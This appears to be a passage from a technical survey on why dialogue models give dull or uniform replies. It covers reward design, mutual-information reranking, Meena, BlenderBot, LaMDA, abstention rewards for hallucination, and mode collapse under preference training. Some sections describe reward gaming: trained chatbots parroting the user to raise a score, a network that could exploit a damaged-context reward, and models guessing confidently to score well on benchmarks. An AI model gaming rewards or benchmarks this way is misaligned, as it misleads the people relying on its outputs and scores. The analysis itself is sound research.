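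Policy gradient has no such limit. A reply that repeats a few words from the message scores slightly above average, so training makes it more probable. The next samples repeat more of the message, and the highest-scoring ones repeat even more. Each step raises the score, and the process stops only when the score can rise no further.

However, reordering does not remove the flaw. Zhou and colleagues found that reordering replies by mutual information doubled the share of words in a reply that also occurred in the last message, from 15.6% to 31.5% on DailyDialog. One speaker said, "You haven't seen my company car, have you?" and the chosen reply was "I haven't seen your company car, have you?" Distinct-2 rose from 0.063 to 0.093, but human ratings of diversity barely changed, from 3.05 to 3.02.

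Zhou and colleagues designed a reward that was meant to avoid copying. They damaged the conversation so far, for example by shuffling its lines or deleting its nouns, and measured how much less probable the reply became:

$$r = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x')$$

Here $x$ is the original conversation and $x'$ is the damaged one. "I don't know" should score low because it fits both. If $x'$ were an unrelated conversation, this would be roughly the full mutual information score, so the formula alone does not rule out copying. But the method, called inverse adversarial training, also used human replies as examples, and word overlap stayed at 15.4%. Human ratings of diversity rose to 3.34. Training only on the network's own replies lowered fluency from 2.86 to 2.68.

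A network could also exploit this reward. Shuffled words are easy to recognise, so the network could earn a high reward for any reply, even a dull one, by giving that reply a low probability whenever the conversation looks damaged. Zhou and colleagues report that their network was more sensitive to the conversation than the other networks, but they tested this with the same kinds of damage they had used in training.

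A program can exploit a score even without training, as See and colleagues' gibberish shows. Their program applied the score to every word in the vocabulary at every step, so a large enough weight could override the model's own probabilities. DialoGPT's reverse model chose among 16 complete replies to which another model had already assigned fairly high probability. That first model supplied the fluency and most of the relevance, so the score only had to separate specific replies from dull ones. During reward training, the score alone had to ensure fluency, relevance and specificity. The obvious next step was to train on the reward while limiting how much the model could change, which Zhang and colleagues left to future work.

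## Larger likelihood-trained models that sample their replies

Instead of designing rewards, some researchers kept likelihood training and changed almost everything else. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) described Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained it only to predict the next piece of a human reply, with no reward and no penalty on common words. The training data contained 40 billion words of public social media conversations, divided into 867 million examples. Each example included up to seven earlier turns, whereas Li and colleagues' networks had received one or two.

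### Sensible and specific replies

Adiwardana and colleagues asked crowd workers whether each reply made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific. When someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" is sensible but not specific, because it would fit dozens of other messages. A reply about Roger Federer is both. A chatbot's score is the average of its percentages of sensible and specific replies.

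The researchers showed why sensibleness is not enough by writing GenericBot, a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". On a fixed set of 1,477 short conversations, workers rated 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT. Specific replies risk being false or contradicting an earlier line, and replies that claim nothing mostly avoid that risk. Training a chatbot only to be sensible would therefore favor generic replies.

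None of GenericBot's replies were specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's, which brought their averages to 35% and 51%. A generic reply that makes sense still gets half credit under this average. A chatbot that made sense only 35% of the time, but was specific whenever it did, would tie with GenericBot.

The researchers also had people chat freely with each system for at least 14 turns.

| Speaker | Sensible | Specific | Average |
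|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 75% | 86% |
| Meena, final version | – | – | 79% |
| Meena, basic version | – | – | 72% |
| Mitsuku | 72% | 40% | 56% |
| Cleverbot | 68% | 45% | 56% |
| DialoGPT | 57% | 39% | 48% |
| XiaoIce | 45% | 17% | 31% |

Some of these comparisons are rough. XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot, was running in a limited version, and its designers aim for long-term engagement. Adiwardana and colleagues tested DialoGPT with their own decoding code, without the reverse model that reorders its replies.

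Meena's final version gained two points from a change in sampling and five from a hand-written rule that discards replies resembling an earlier turn. About a third of the basic version's conversations contained such repetition. In one, it told the user five times that it would love to go to Japan. Likelihood training had not eliminated the repetition that Li and colleagues' information flow reward was meant to prevent.

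### Better predictions and better ratings

A lower perplexity means better predictions. For a text of $N$ words or word pieces $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A model that gave every piece a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10. Likelihood training lowers perplexity on the training data.

Meena's best perplexity was 10.2 per word piece. Its data had about 1.5 pieces per word, so the equivalent perplexity per word is about 35, in the same range as Serban and colleagues' figures for film scripts. Perplexities are only comparable if the test text and the vocabulary are the same.

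Adiwardana and colleagues compared versions of Meena that differed in size, training time and type of network but shared the same data and decoding rule. Versions with lower perplexity got better ratings. In live chats, a linear fit on perplexity explained 93% of the variation in the average score ($R^2 = 0.93$). On the fixed conversations, it explained 93% of the variation in sensibleness and 94% in specificity.

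This is good evidence that likelihood was not simply the wrong objective. If it had favoured dull replies, Meena should have become duller as its perplexity fell, but its replies became more specific. Serban and colleagues also lowered perplexity and still got generic replies, but they used beam search.

### Twenty samples, then the most probable

Meena's decoding rule, called sample-and-rank, draws 20 complete replies at random and sends the one with the highest probability. It falls between plain sampling, which seldom produces the most probable replies, which tend to be generic, and a search for the single most probable reply.

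Sample-and-rank does not rule out generic replies. Suppose again that "I don't know" has a probability of 2% and every specific reply has 0.1%. If "I don't know" is among the samples, the ranking selects it because it is the most probable. The chance that it is sampled is 2% with one sample, 33% with 20 and over 99.9% with 400.

Drawing 20 samples scored about ten points higher than drawing one. With 400 samples, sensibleness fell and specificity changed little. If the most probable replies had been generic, one would expect specificity to fall rather than sensibleness, since "I don't know" is usually sensible and never specific.

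Beam search on the same network produced replies that fit this result. Asked "Why do you like the ocean?", the network ranked "Why don't you like the ocean?" first, followed by variations on "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." These replies are poor, but they are about the ocean. One of the sampled replies was in the voice of someone who had moved to Hawaii to study marine biology. This is only one question, but it suggests that the most probable replies were still bad, though not because they were generic.

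One of Meena's data filters may explain the difference. Adiwardana and colleagues removed every message that occurred more than 100 times. In a collection this large, "I don't know" would exceed that limit even if people said it only once in a million messages. Meena was probably never trained on it as a complete reply, although longer versions such as "I dunno. It's beautiful, I guess" could remain. So Meena was still trained with the likelihood objective, but on data without the most common human replies.

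Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, help explain why 20 samples worked better than 400. They had GPT-2, an earlier language model from OpenAI, continue short passages, and asked people to rate 100 of the results. Ratings rose with the model's log-probability up to about −58 for 30 word pieces and then fell. The most probable texts tended to repeat themselves or the passage. Texts more probable than this peak made up less than 0.5% of what the model would produce by sampling, so 20 samples would include one less than 10% of the time, while 400 samples could include one up to 87% of the time. Choosing the most probable of a few samples therefore removes many of the badly worded texts and rarely selects one from beyond the peak.

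### Making replies longer

A few months after Meena, Facebook researchers got good results from beam search with their BlenderBot models, described in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020). They trained the models to maximize likelihood, first on 1.5 billion Reddit comments and then on smaller collections of conversations in which crowd workers showed personality, knowledge and empathy.

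Roller and colleagues suspected beam search's replies seemed dull partly because they were short, so they blocked the end marker until a reply reached a minimum number of word pieces. "I don't know" is too short, so the model has to add something. Raters read conversations between copies of the 2.7-billion-parameter model and chose the speaker they would prefer to talk to at length.

| Minimum length | Preferred the minimum | Preferred no minimum |
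|---|---|---|
| 5 pieces | 52% | 48% |
| 10 pieces | 68% | 32% |
| 20 pieces | 83% | 17% |
| 40 pieces | 82% | 18% |

The minimum reply length also had a large effect when people chatted with the model. Without a minimum, raters were evenly split between BlenderBot's conversations and Meena's. With a minimum of 20 pieces, they preferred BlenderBot's by 75% to 25%. When raters compared BlenderBot's conversations with ones between two humans, the minimum raised the share who preferred BlenderBot's from 21% to 49%. The average reply grew from 9.5 pieces to 21.3, while humans talking to each other averaged 18.

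Once the minimum was in place, the choice between beam search and sampling seemed to matter little. Raters were evenly split between beam search and a common form of sampling, and preferred sample-and-rank to beam search by only 52% to 48%. However, each comparison had only about 140 judgements. A split had to reach roughly 59% to 41% to be statistically significant, so the comparisons could have missed a moderate advantage for either method.

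Raters therefore disliked beam search in large part because its replies were short, but longer replies could still be generic. In 100 conversations with crowd workers, the model used "have any hobbies" 34 times and "lot of fun" 39 times. The same number of human lines contained neither phrase. The model used "do you have" 110 times, and humans used it 6 times. Roller and colleagues acknowledge that the "I don't know" problem remained in this form, and that raters who see one short conversation at a time have little chance to notice the repetition.

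Unlikelihood training cut "Do you have" to 60 occurrences but barely changed "That sounds like", which went from 36 to 37. Raters preferred the model trained this way by 54% to 46%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### What size contributed

Meena differed from the chatbots of 2015 in size, data, context length and decoding. Its success shows that likelihood training can produce specific replies, but because all four changed at once, it doesn't show which change was necessary.

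BlenderBot's results give some reason to doubt that size was the cause. A version with 90 million parameters, about a thirtieth of Meena's, beat Meena by 61% to 39% when its replies had to meet the minimum length. The largest version, with 9.4 billion parameters, had lower perplexity than the 2.7-billion version, but raters preferred the smaller one by 56% to 44%. Khayrallah and Sedoc also found that better training settings could make a small network rank human replies above "I don't know", at least on its training data.

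Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly with Google's next chatbot, LaMDA. They trained models of three sizes by likelihood on dialogue and web text, and used a similar form of sample-and-rank and the same 1,477 conversations. They also had workers rate whether replies were interesting, meaning witty, insightful or likely to catch someone's attention.

| Model | Sensible | Specific | Interesting |
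|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 76.6% | 46.5% | 10.8% |
| 8 billion | 79.1% | 46.5% | 11.3% |
| 137 billion | 80.2% | 49.8% | 15.8% |
| 2 billion, after fine-tuning | 81.8% | 74.8% | 23.4% |
| 137 billion, after fine-tuning | 92.3% | 79.0% | 25.7% |

Making the model nearly 70 times larger raised specificity by only 3.3 points, while fine-tuning the smallest model raised it by 28.3. Crowd workers had labelled replies as sensible, specific or interesting, and fine-tuning taught the model to predict these labels. The researchers used the predictions to rank candidate replies and to select 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million for further likelihood training. They did not use policy gradient, but the predictions gave the system a direct measure of specificity, which neither likelihood training nor a larger model had provided.

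The kind of training data probably mattered too. Meena had trained entirely on filtered conversations, whereas only half of LaMDA's data was dialogue. Before fine-tuning, the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model averaged 65% for sensibleness and specificity, while Meena had scored 74% with similar sampling and about a fiftieth of the parameters. Different workers rated the two systems, so the gap is approximate.

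### More recent models

Most-probable decoding can still fail on open-ended text, even with larger models. In *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) had the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 continue news articles, encyclopedia entries and books. Before any training as an assistant, the model scored between 18 and 41 out of 100 on MAUVE with beam search, and between 91 and 95 with sampling at a tuned temperature. The beam search outputs were full of repetition. For the assistant version, the scores were much closer, at 71 to 95 for beam search and 80 to 97 for sampling. Shi and colleagues attribute the smaller gap partly to the assistant version's more confident predictions. On the news articles, the average entropy of the next-word probabilities had fallen from 2.37 to 0.52, which left fewer likely words to sample.

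In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) returned to the original task of imitating one side of a human conversation. They trained a general language model with 8 billion parameters by likelihood on the users' side of about 344,000 conversations with ChatGPT, and also gave it a short description of what the user wanted. Its opening messages scored 94.6% for variety, where 100% means that no two messages share any words. Real users' openings scored 94.0%, and those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI assistant instructed to play a user, scored 74.4%. Likelihood training had reproduced the variety of human wording almost exactly, although the test covered opening messages rather than replies, and the descriptions supplied some of the variety. The 8-billion-parameter model also did better than a 1-billion-parameter one on every measure.

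Replies that are more varied in this way can still be lower in quality. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared two versions of the open model Qwen3-14B by sampling ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouping those with similar wording. Answers from the version trained only to predict text fell into 9.26 groups on average, compared with 3.58 for the assistant version. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), the text-prediction version of Llama-3-8B gave 3.15 times as many different answers as the assistant version, but another model scored the assistant version's quality 5.95 times as high.

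Likelihood training can also reduce variety if the examples are narrow enough. The first stage in making an assistant is usually likelihood training on example answers to instructions. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that answers to the same request were already much more alike after this stage. Even models that had not gone through this stage settled on preferred answers under certain prompts. In controlled experiments, training on examples strengthened patterns the model already favoured but failed to teach it others.

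## When "I don't know" is the right answer

A speaker may say "I don't know" to avoid giving an answer, or because they don't have one. A penalty on the phrase applies equally in both cases, since it depends only on the words. The methods that made the phrase rarer therefore also discouraged it when it was true.

### Informative or truthful

Under the maxims for conversation that Grice set out in 1975, speakers should be informative (quantity), be truthful and say only what they have evidence for (quality), be relevant, and be clear. Khayrallah and Sedoc, who named their measure after the maxim of quantity, illustrate the maxims with the question "What color is grass?" The reply "I don't know" breaks the maxim of quantity, and "Grass is purple" breaks the maxim of quality.

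Khayrallah and Sedoc count "I don't know" as a violation if the system could have given a better answer. Almost anyone could give a better answer when asked the colour of grass. But when someone asks for the colour of a stranger's front door, the two maxims conflict. "Green" sounds informative but would be a guess, while "I don't know" is true and withholds nothing. Whether the phrase is a fault depends on what the speaker knows, which can't be determined from the question or the reply.

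In the sample replies that Li and colleagues published in 2016, the system trained on rewards was sometimes livelier but less truthful than the mutual information system. Asked "What's your full name?", the mutual information system replied "I have no idea", while the reward-trained system replied "What's yours?", which keeps the conversation going but doesn't answer the question. "I have no idea" would be absurd from a person, but it was closer to the truth because neither program had a name. When asked whether it played football, the mutual information system said no, while the reward-trained system falsely replied "Yes. I love football!"

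Invented answers do little harm in small talk, where a chatbot can play a character. But the 2016 reward, including its list of eight dull phrases, doesn't depend on whether a claim is true, so it would work the same way if the user had asked about the dose of a medicine.

### Two reasons for a low probability

The mutual information score has the same gap. Suppose someone asks a model for the birthday of a person it has no information about. The model gives "I don't know" a probability of 20% and divides the other 80% equally among 365 dates, so each date gets about 0.22%. Decoding that picks the most probable reply returns "I don't know", which is the right reply.

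Suppose that "I don't know" makes up 1% of replies in general and each date makes up one in a million. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a date has a mutual information score of 0.78 and "I don't know" has 0.69. With $\lambda = 1$, the scores are 7.69 and 3.00. In both cases the program picks a date, which has a one in 365 chance of being correct.

When someone asks "What are you doing?", each specific reply has a low probability because many replies are acceptable. When the question is about a birthday, each date has a low probability because only one is correct and the model cannot identify it. The score corrects for the low probability in the same way in both cases, because a wrong birthday is as strongly associated with the question as the right one.

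### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Current language models often give a specific answer when the right one is "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

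Kalai and colleagues trace some of these errors to the first stage of training, likelihood training on a large body of text. A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict the text badly, so training discourages that answer. Birthdays follow no learnable pattern, and a fact that occurs only once in the text is hard to distinguish from one that never occurs. For large collections of text and models with roughly calibrated probabilities, they prove that the error rate on such facts is at least about the share that occurs exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur once, the expected error rate on birthdays is at least 20%, even if every statement in the text is true.

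Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead of answering. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still rate it below a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$. "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is better whenever there is any chance of success.

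Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and each can answer 60 correctly. On the other 40, one outputs "I don't know", while the other guesses and is right a quarter of the time. The model that guesses gets 70 right and 30 wrong, so it scores higher if only right answers count. It loses that lead if each wrong answer is penalized by at least a third of a point.

| Points for a wrong answer | Expected score, abstaining | Expected score, guessing |
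|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| −1 | 60 | 40 |
| −9 | 60 | −200 |

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold $t$, and that a wrong answer should cost $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score of an answer is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of one point, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of nine. They want the established benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a separate test for hallucinations would carry little weight against many tests that reward guessing.

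The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only which behaviour a test favours, not how strongly benchmark scores have shaped the models that companies release.

### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, introduced a test that measures guessing directly. The test began with 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and abstentions. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59% therefore gives wrong answers to about 24% of all the questions.

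The rates differ greatly between leading models. The OpenAI figures below come from two publications by Artificial Analysis, a September report (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November. The Chinese news site Huxiu gave the October figures for Google's models in *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026).

| Model | Month of report, 2026 | Hallucination rate |
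|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |

A model that knows more does not necessarily guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra gave more correct answers than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2, but it still guessed on most of the questions it could not answer correctly. A model can also guess less without losing knowledge, since GPT-6 Astra's lower guessing rate did not come with lower accuracy.

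A low rate is not an achievement by itself. The lowest rate on an Artificial Analysis leaderboard was 1%, scored by MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. GenericBot, the program that answers every question with "I don't know", would score 0%. The rate also counts confident mistakes as guesses and leaves out correct guesses.

Some mainstream scoring has moved in the direction Kalai and colleagues wanted. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm's overall index of model ability weights accuracy on this test at 10% and a low hallucination rate at 5%. In the example of 100 questions, the model that abstains would earn 11 of the 15 available points and the one that guesses 7. On accuracy alone, the guesser would lead 7 to 6.

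### Rewarding abstention

Training experiments provide direct evidence, which the benchmark argument lacks. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on factual questions with two different rewards. The right-or-wrong reward gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else. The three-way reward gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, performed when it also received search results for each question.

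| Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Likelihood training on the answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention, as one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' arithmetic. The three-way reward produced half as many wrong answers, but the share of correct answers was 3.7 points lower. Correct answers fell further for another open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Tested without search results on four benchmarks, it went from 22.7% correct to 18.6% on average, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

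The training method is a form of policy gradient that samples several replies to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. If two of eight replies are correct, five are wrong and one is "I don't know", the average reward is −0.375, so the abstention scores above average and becomes more probable. If five are correct and two are wrong, the average is 0.375 and the abstention becomes less probable. Training therefore encourages the model to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong and discourages it from abstaining on those it usually gets right.

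If abstaining earns a reward of $a$, answering has a higher expected reward when the probability of being correct exceeds $(1+a)/2$. Wei and colleagues tried abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. The model abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions, respectively. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by 3.6 percentage points but correct answers by 6.1. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar trade-off, with moderate rewards reducing errors without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

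Training a model to abstain can bring back the generic reply. For one comparison, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question. If none was correct, they replaced the recorded answer with "I don't know", then used likelihood training on the new data. The resulting model said "I don't know" to 91.3% of a set of school maths problems, a subject outside the training data, and solved 2.4%. Without this training, the model solved 83.0%. The model trained on the three-way reward abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

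A fixed three-way reward can fail in a similar way, according to *KARL* (2026). Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and abstaining always scores above average there. The model may then learn to abstain on everything before it has found any correct answers. Once all its replies to a question earn the same reward, comparing them no longer provides a training signal. Wei and colleagues' models avoided this collapse, so the danger probably depends on how often a model can answer the questions at the start.

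### Uncertain wording and actual uncertainty

Rewarding the phrase "I don't know" would be no better than penalising it, because a model can sound uncertain about things it gets right. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 150 human essays with 75 written by language models. Wording that sounded doubtful without giving specific grounds for doubt was about twice as frequent in the models' essays. Part of the difference may come from the instructions, which told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat hesitant language as evidence of what a model knows.

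Repeated attempts at the same question are better evidence. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used them to estimate a model's confidence and adjusted the reward for abstaining accordingly. This had a modest advantage over a fixed three-way reward, beating it on 17 of 31 sets of questions without lowering accuracy.

The estimate of what the model knows also has to be updated as the model learns. In one variant, Wei and colleagues gave the full reward for abstaining on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. The share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones was 32.7 points, compared with 37.2 for the simple three-way reward. They suggest that the labels went out of date during training. A reward that separates an honest "I don't know" from an evasive one has to depend on what the model currently knows. A list of phrases doesn't show this, and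 a mutual information score can be just as high for a wrong answer as for the right one.

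## Rewards learned from human preferences and uniform replies

Li and colleagues wrote in 2016 that a dialogue system should ideally receive its rewards from people. Developers of today's assistants collect such rewards indirectly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, developers train a second model to predict their choices, and that model's scores become the reward for policy gradient training. Human judgement replaces a hand-written list of dull phrases, but researchers now complain about a different kind of uniformity.

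The complaint about chatbots in 2015 was that they gave the same reply to many different messages, whereas the current complaint is that an assistant gives nearly the same reply each time it receives the same message. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that is asked five times for a joke about coffee and each time tells the one about the coffee that filed a police report because it got mugged.

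That joke is not a generic reply, since it would make no sense as an answer to a question about trains. A mutual information reward would not discourage repeating it, since the reward allows one fixed joke per topic. Researchers call it mode collapse when a model concentrates on a few answers even though many would be acceptable.

Preference training can reduce variety both among replies to the same input and across inputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reports that Kirk and colleagues found both effects for summaries in 2024, but no meaningful difference for general instructions.

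### Learning a reward from comparisons

The usual model of human choices, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each reply a score $r$. It assumes that people prefer reply $y$ to reply $y'$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

If two replies have equal scores, people split evenly between them, and if the first scores 1 point higher, about 73% of people choose it. The reward model is a network trained to assign scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It can then score any number of new replies without a human judge.

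A single score cannot represent raters who want different things. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 31,250 human ratings and comparisons of replies to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each example. Reward models matched these judgements less closely when raters disagreed about replies of similar overall quality.

### The best model under a penalised reward

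If training only raises the reward, the model ends up producing whatever scores highest. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that this inevitably leaves a language model with almost no variety. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a limit that was missing when DialoGPT learned to parrot its users. For a message $x$, training then raises

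$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,r(x,y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

Here $p$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. To find the best $\pi$, define

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward then equals $\beta \log\frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, and substituting this into the objective leaves

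$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

Training can change only the last sum, which is zero if $\pi = q$ and positive otherwise. The best model is therefore $q$, which is the starting model with each reply's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled.

When $\beta$ is small, a small difference in reward has a large effect on which reply the model chooses. Suppose the starting model gives two replies the same probability and 55% of raters prefer the first, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.20. With $\beta = 1$, the best model chooses the first reply 55% of the time, matching the raters. With $\beta = 0.05$, it chooses that reply 98% of the time. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) warn in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that training can in this way turn a slight majority among raters into a strong preference for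 the majority's view.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because the best model gives some probability to every reply the starting model could produce. This guarantee is weak. With $\beta = 0.05$, if two replies are equally likely under the starting model and one scores a point lower, the best model gives it about two billionths of the other's probability.

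GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that collapse is often the optimal solution to the objective. Under common settings, such as a weak penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers, the best model concentrates on a few outputs. Equal rewards are not enough to prevent this because they multiply the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. If two correct answers have starting probabilities of 2% and 0.1%, the first remains 20 times as likely. The researchers also found that the reverse penalty, which averages over the starting model's replies instead of the trained model's, tends to have the same problem, although many people expected it to preserve variety.

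The training process is a third source of concentration. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that training to maximise the average reward favours outcomes that are already common. Suppose reply A has a probability of 20% and reply B 10%, both earn a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The average reward is 0.3, so A and B are each 0.7 above average. But A comes up twice as often, so training reinforces it twice as much in total, and the gap between their probabilities grows even though A is no better than B.

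Sinha and colleagues overstate their case when they call the resulting collapse inevitable even with a penalty, because the optimal model under the penalty keeps equally good replies in their original ratio. Some developers now train without a penalty, and the argument applies better there.

### A preference for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the raters. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters favour such text even when it is no better, their choices have what Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias. They model it as an extra term in the reward:

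$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log p(y \mid x)$$

The starting model's probability stands in for familiarity, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Under this reward, the best model's probabilities are proportional to

$$p(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose again that "I don't know" has a probability of 2% and each of 980 specific replies has 0.1%, and that raters consider them equally good. If $\alpha = \beta$, the exponent is 2. The squared probabilities are 0.0004 for "I don't know" and 0.000001 for each specific reply, or 0.00098 for all 980. After rescaling, "I don't know" makes up 29% of the outputs. If $\alpha = 2\beta$, it makes up 89% of them. Sampling restored variety to the networks of 2015 because their probabilities were still spread out, but it cannot do so once training has concentrated the probabilities.

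The mutual information score has the opposite effect, because it divides by a reply's general frequency. In the example used to explain that score, "I don't know" was 20 times as probable as a specific reply to the same message. Typicality bias with $\alpha = \beta$ would raise this ratio to 400, while mutual information with $\lambda = 0.5$ puts the specific reply ahead by a factor of 1.6.

Raters may dislike "I don't know". If they give the specific reply a true reward that is higher by $6\beta$, this cancels the 400-fold lead. But disliking dull replies doesn't help raters choose between two good jokes, so the more familiar joke still has an advantage. Preference training could therefore remove the stock phrase and still give every user the same joke about coffee.

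*Verbalized Sampling* looks for the bias in real data using HelpSteer, a collection of replies that people rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compares 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. Replies to which a language model assigned higher probability tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one language model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

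This is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but familiarity may not be the reason. Probable text may also be clearer, and matching the replies for correctness doesn't rule that out. The estimate is hard to use in the formula because the test used the log-probability per word piece, while the formula uses the log-probability of a whole reply. If $\beta$ were 0.1, inserting 0.57 directly would give an exponent of 6.7, but converting it first for a reply of 100 pieces would give about 1.06.

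### How similar are current replies?

Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They measured similarity as the cosine between numerical representations of the replies. In 79% of cases, a model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto for a social media page about success.

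A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Replies to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible replies to the same request should be more alike than that. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared replies to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one calling time a river and another calling it a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is real but smaller than the original comparison suggested.

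Schaeffer and colleagues also counted the metaphors and found that replies compared time to a river in 80.5% of 750 replies from 15 newer models and 90.2% of 2,150 replies from the original study. People have made this comparison since antiquity, and neither group of researchers measured how often people choose it today, so the models may partly be reproducing a human habit.

Random numbers avoid this difficulty because the correct distribution is known. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of 200 attempts. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52%.

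### Which stage of training reduces variety

Jang and colleagues also compared assistants with the text-prediction models they were built from. Each model had to choose among options with stated probabilities, and the error was the share of probability it misplaced. From text-prediction model to assistant, the error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. According to its public description, the Mistral assistant was trained only to maximize the likelihood of example text, so learned rewards cannot be the sole cause of the increase.

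OLMo-2's developers released a model from every training stage, and the error grew with each stage, from 0.236 for the text-prediction model to 0.321 after training on examples, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after training on rewards for checkable answers. A Qwen model's error barely changed after extra training on non-instruction text, so more training does not in itself increase the error.

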